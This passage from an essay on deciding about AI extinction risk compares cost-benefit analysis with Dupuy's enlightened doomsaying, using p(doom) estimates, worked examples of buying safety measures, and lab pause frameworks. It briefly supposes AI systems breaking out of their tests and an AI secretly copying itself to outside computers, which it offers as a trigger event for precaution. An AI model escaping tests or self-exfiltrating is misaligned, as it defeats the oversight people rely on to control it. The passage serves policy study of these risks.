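Growiec and Prettner have done most to extend this work. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, revised 2026), they study a planner with a risk aversion of 1.5 who discounts the future at 3 percent a year and expects AI to raise growth to 30 percent. This planner would accept up to about a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction. (Their text prints 0.0028 percent, but their table gives 0.0028 as a proportion.) With a risk aversion of 1 the limit is 45 percent, and with 2 it is about one in 87,000.

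For risk-aversion coefficients above 1, their limits are much stricter than Jones's, largely because they value life differently. Their results fit a model in which people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life is no better than death. A year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption if the coefficient is 1.5, and about 47,000 times if it is 2. Jones's limits are more believable because nobody behaves as if life were worth that much.

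Growiec and Prettner also consider a certain but delayed doom, which is close to Dupuy's idea of a catastrophe that people can only postpone. Under the same assumptions, the planner would accept an AI that made everyone rich and then killed them all only if it took at least 196 years to do so. Cost-benefit analysis can evidently handle a fixed catastrophe without a new theory of time, as long as the date is known.

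### The number nobody knows

Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right amount of spending is. The main reason is that each of these calculations requires someone to guess a probability. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) adds that such models assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without accounting for whether it would have an incentive to.

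In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts argued for months with "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, but a quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more and a quarter said 0.25 percent or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38 percent. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites another study in which worried forecasters and sceptics gave estimates of 25 percent and 0.1 percent, a 250-fold difference.

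The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't use any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. She can count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. She can calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they use small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, but no such theory exists for AI. Or she can point to her record of good judgement.

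A forecaster's good record wouldn't help much either, because standard scoring rules barely penalize overestimates of small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1 percent. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster is worse under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial guess that reasonable people can reject.

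This is a strong argument against quoting 5 percent as if somebody had measured it. Their advice to governments is weaker. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development because they expect restrictions to increase the risk of extinction. One reader of the essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. A government that adopts only policies that would help at zero risk is also acting on a probability estimate of zero.

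Lohn would have experts report their ignorance separately. He imagines a die with six sides, of which you have seen three, one with a star and two blank. You know that at least one side in six has a star, and he calls that fraction your degree of belief. As many as four sides in six could have a star, which he calls plausibility. An expert who gives a 25 percent chance of catastrophe may have strong evidence for a 75 percent chance that it won't happen, so its plausibility is also 25 percent. Or she may know almost nothing, in which case the belief could be 0.1 percent and the plausibility 99.7 percent. Policymakers who hear only "25 percent" can't tell these cases apart.

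### One measure, two ways of deciding

Suppose a catastrophe with probability p would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and a measure that halves p would itself cause a loss of 20. The measure reduces the expected loss from the catastrophe by 500p, so a cost-benefit analyst adopts it when p is above 4 percent. Someone who treats the catastrophe as certain sets p at 1, expects the measure to prevent a loss of 500, and adopts it.

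Published estimates fall on both sides of 4 percent. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay-contest entry by Bates, gives a best estimate of 1.6 percent for catastrophe from AI that escapes control. The estimates in the table concern slightly different events and dates, but comparing them still shows how much the estimate depends on whom the analyst asks.

| Whose estimate | Probability | Expected saving | Buy at 20? |
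|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group cited by Lohn | 0.1% | 0.5 | No |
| Median superforecaster | 0.38% | 1.9 | No |
| Bates | 1.6% | 8 | No |
| Median expert in the tournament | 3% | 15 | No |
| Median AI researcher in Grace's survey | 5% | 25 | Yes |
| Most worried quarter of tournament experts | 12% or more | 60 or more | Yes |
| Worried group cited by Lohn | 25% | 125 | Yes |
| Someone who treats doom as certain | 100% | 500 | Yes |

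The analyst needs the average of her risk estimates to decide on the measure, so a low best guess isn't enough to reject it. Bates warns that averages mislead when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and finds it more likely than not that the risk is below 3 percent. But if the analyst thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the risk is 0.5 percent and a 40 percent chance that it is 12 percent, her average is 5.1 percent. She should then buy the measure, even though she thinks the risk is probably tiny.

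The cost of a precaution matters as much as the probability. A measure that halves the same risk for 1 instead of 20 is worth buying at any probability above 0.2 percent, and everyone in the table except the sceptics would accept it. People who disagree about p can often agree that it is above some low figure, so they can adopt many cheap precautions while they keep arguing about the expensive ones.

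Someone who treats doom as certain has no such limit on price. He would pay up to 500 for the measure, and the same to halve any other catastrophe anyone named. He also has to think the measure could change the outcome, or it would be worth nothing to him.

### How the two approaches compare

Dupuy's method has an advantage over cost-benefit analysis because it tries to overcome disbelief in the catastrophe. A finance minister can read that her country should spend 8 percent of GDP on AI safety, find no mistake in the calculation, and do nothing. But the advantage is theoretical, since nobody has tested whether Dupuy's message would persuade her to act. There is also reason to expect the opposite. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner find that a greater threat of extinction makes people more impatient, and so less willing to invest in avoiding it. If a research programme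 takes 20 years to produce results, the chance that anybody will be alive to benefit is 82 percent with a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, but only 12 percent with a yearly risk of 10 percent.

Cost-benefit analysis is clearly better for calibration, meaning that events someone calls 10 percent likely happen about a tenth of the time. An analyst who starts at 5 percent can move to 2 or 20 as evidence comes in, and change her spending accordingly. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts at exactly 100 percent stays there whatever he learns. The analyst's advantage is smaller than her precise figures suggest, because nobody can check her estimate for extinction itself, though she can still check her forecasts of smaller things, such as how often AI systems break out of their tests.

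Cost-benefit analysis is much better at keeping spending in proportion to risk. It allows up to 15 for the measure at a 3 percent risk and up to 60 at 12 percent, while treating the catastrophe as certain allows 500. Shulman and Thornley describe a similar excess among longtermists, who give great weight to people who may live in the distant future. Taken literally, the longtermist argument implies that governments should reduce the risk of extinction even at extreme cost to people alive now, which no democracy could accept. Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without demanding such sacrifices. Dupuy could use epsilon, the small chance of accident he leaves in the future, to limit what people should pay. But if he values the measure at 5 because epsilon is 1 percent, he is doing cost-benefit analysis.

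When several dangers compete for the same money, treating each one as certain gives no way to choose between them. If a government treats ten equally large catastrophes as certain but can afford only five measures of equal cost, every measure looks equally good. An analyst with rough probability estimates can rank a one-in-fifty danger above a one-in-a-million danger.

Enlightened doomsaying has even more trouble with dangers whose remedies conflict. Someone who treats extinction by AI as fixed will want to stop building it, while someone who treats a hostile country's victory in the race as fixed will want to build faster. A third person could mourn in advance the 40 million people who might die for each year of delay, if Jones's assumption about medicine is right. Noah's performance would work equally well for all three. Dupuy's reply that people should be stricter about which catastrophes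 they call possible doesn't help, because all three are possible. Cost-benefit analysis is much better on this criterion, even with poor numbers.

The cost of a false alarm depends on the price of the measure. If the true risk is 0.38 percent, buying the measure at 20 wastes about 18 on average. If the true risk is 12 percent, refusing it loses 40 on average. So for cheap measures, a doomsayer who exaggerates may do less harm than an analyst who underestimates. But a doomsayer who pays 400 for the same measure when the risk is 3 percent wastes 385 on average. Critics add that alarm does damage by drawing money into an AI race. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings about extinction caused the recent rise in investment, and think the success of ChatGPT explains it better. The two approaches work about equally well for cheap, reversible precautions, and cost-benefit analysis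 is safer for everything else.

Doomsaying does best on coordination between rivals, but only in a narrow range of cases. Suppose five countries would share a loss of 1,000 equally, and any one of them could pay 20 for a measure that halves the expected loss for them all. If the catastrophe has probability p, paying saves a country 100p on average, so one that considers only its own losses will pay only if p is above 20 percent. A country certain of the catastrophe expects to save 100, so it pays without waiting for the others. With fifty countries, each would save at most 10, so even certainty wouldn't persuade any of them to pay. This fits the earlier finding that Dupuy's method suits a few nuclear powers better than a world of polluters.

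The five countries could also agree to pay 4 each, which brings the limit back down to 4 percent. Cost-benefit analysis can show them that this agreement is worthwhile, but it can't make them trust each other. Jones thinks AI companies impose large costs on everyone else, and asks whether governments should tax advanced chips and use the money for safety research. A tax would work whether or not the companies believed in the danger. Doomsaying could do harm if it made firms certain that their rivals would race, since they would then race too.

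### Agreeing in advance what to do

People can borrow from Dupuy without accepting his theory of time, for example by agreeing on a trigger, which is a promise to act if a particular event happens. Suppose people who disagree about today's AI risk would all support the measure if they put the risk at 4 percent. To reach that figure, someone who starts at 3 percent needs evidence that is only about 1.3 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Someone who starts at 0.38 percent needs evidence about 11 times as likely, and a sceptic at 0.1 percent needs evidence about 42 times as likely. If they can name an event that would be strong enough evidence for the sceptic, such as an AI system secretly copying itself to outside computers, they can all promise now to act if it happens.

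This borrows Dupuy's idea of deciding now by imagining a definite future event. In his terms, though, it belongs to occurring time, since the event may never happen. Like a conditional warning, it avoids his problem with false prophecy. His warning about ecosystems still applies. An agreed trigger is useless if the first clear sign of danger comes when it is too late to stop, so the parties should choose early signs and accept some false alarms.

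In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a framework of this kind, naming dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards required before the company continues. Such a threshold led to OpenAI's pause in August 2026 over its next model's hacking ability. In Lohn's terms, the company acted on the plausibility of danger without waiting for strong belief. That is fairly close to Dupuy's 2003 advice to reason as if a possible catastrophe were necessary, but the company's precaution applies to one named danger and ends when tests don't find it.

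But a company can rewrite its own threshold when keeping it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it weakened its pledge to pause. Dupuy wanted the future to be as fixed as the past, and a voluntary framework is far from that. A law or treaty would be more fixed, because a company couldn't change it alone. Governments could still revise it as they learned more, which is what Godard asks of precautionary measures.

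Scenario exercises that look back from a disaster use the most of Dupuy's method. The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a "premortem", in which a team about to start a project supposes that the project has already failed and each member writes down why. A company could do the same before releasing an AI system by telling its staff that it is 2030, the system has caused a catastrophe, and they have to write the report of the inquiry. Like Noah, the staff would describe a future disaster as if it had already happened, but they would only have to assume it for an afternoon, without believing it. They may find weak points that they would have missed while defending their plans.

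The exercise is less useful for deciding how much to spend, because a detailed story of disaster tends to feel more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable. Once the staff have listed how the system could fail, they should stop pretending that disaster is certain and estimate roughly how likely each failure is and what it would cost to prevent. They can then fix the inexpensive ones immediately and decide what conditions would prompt them to fix the expensive ones.
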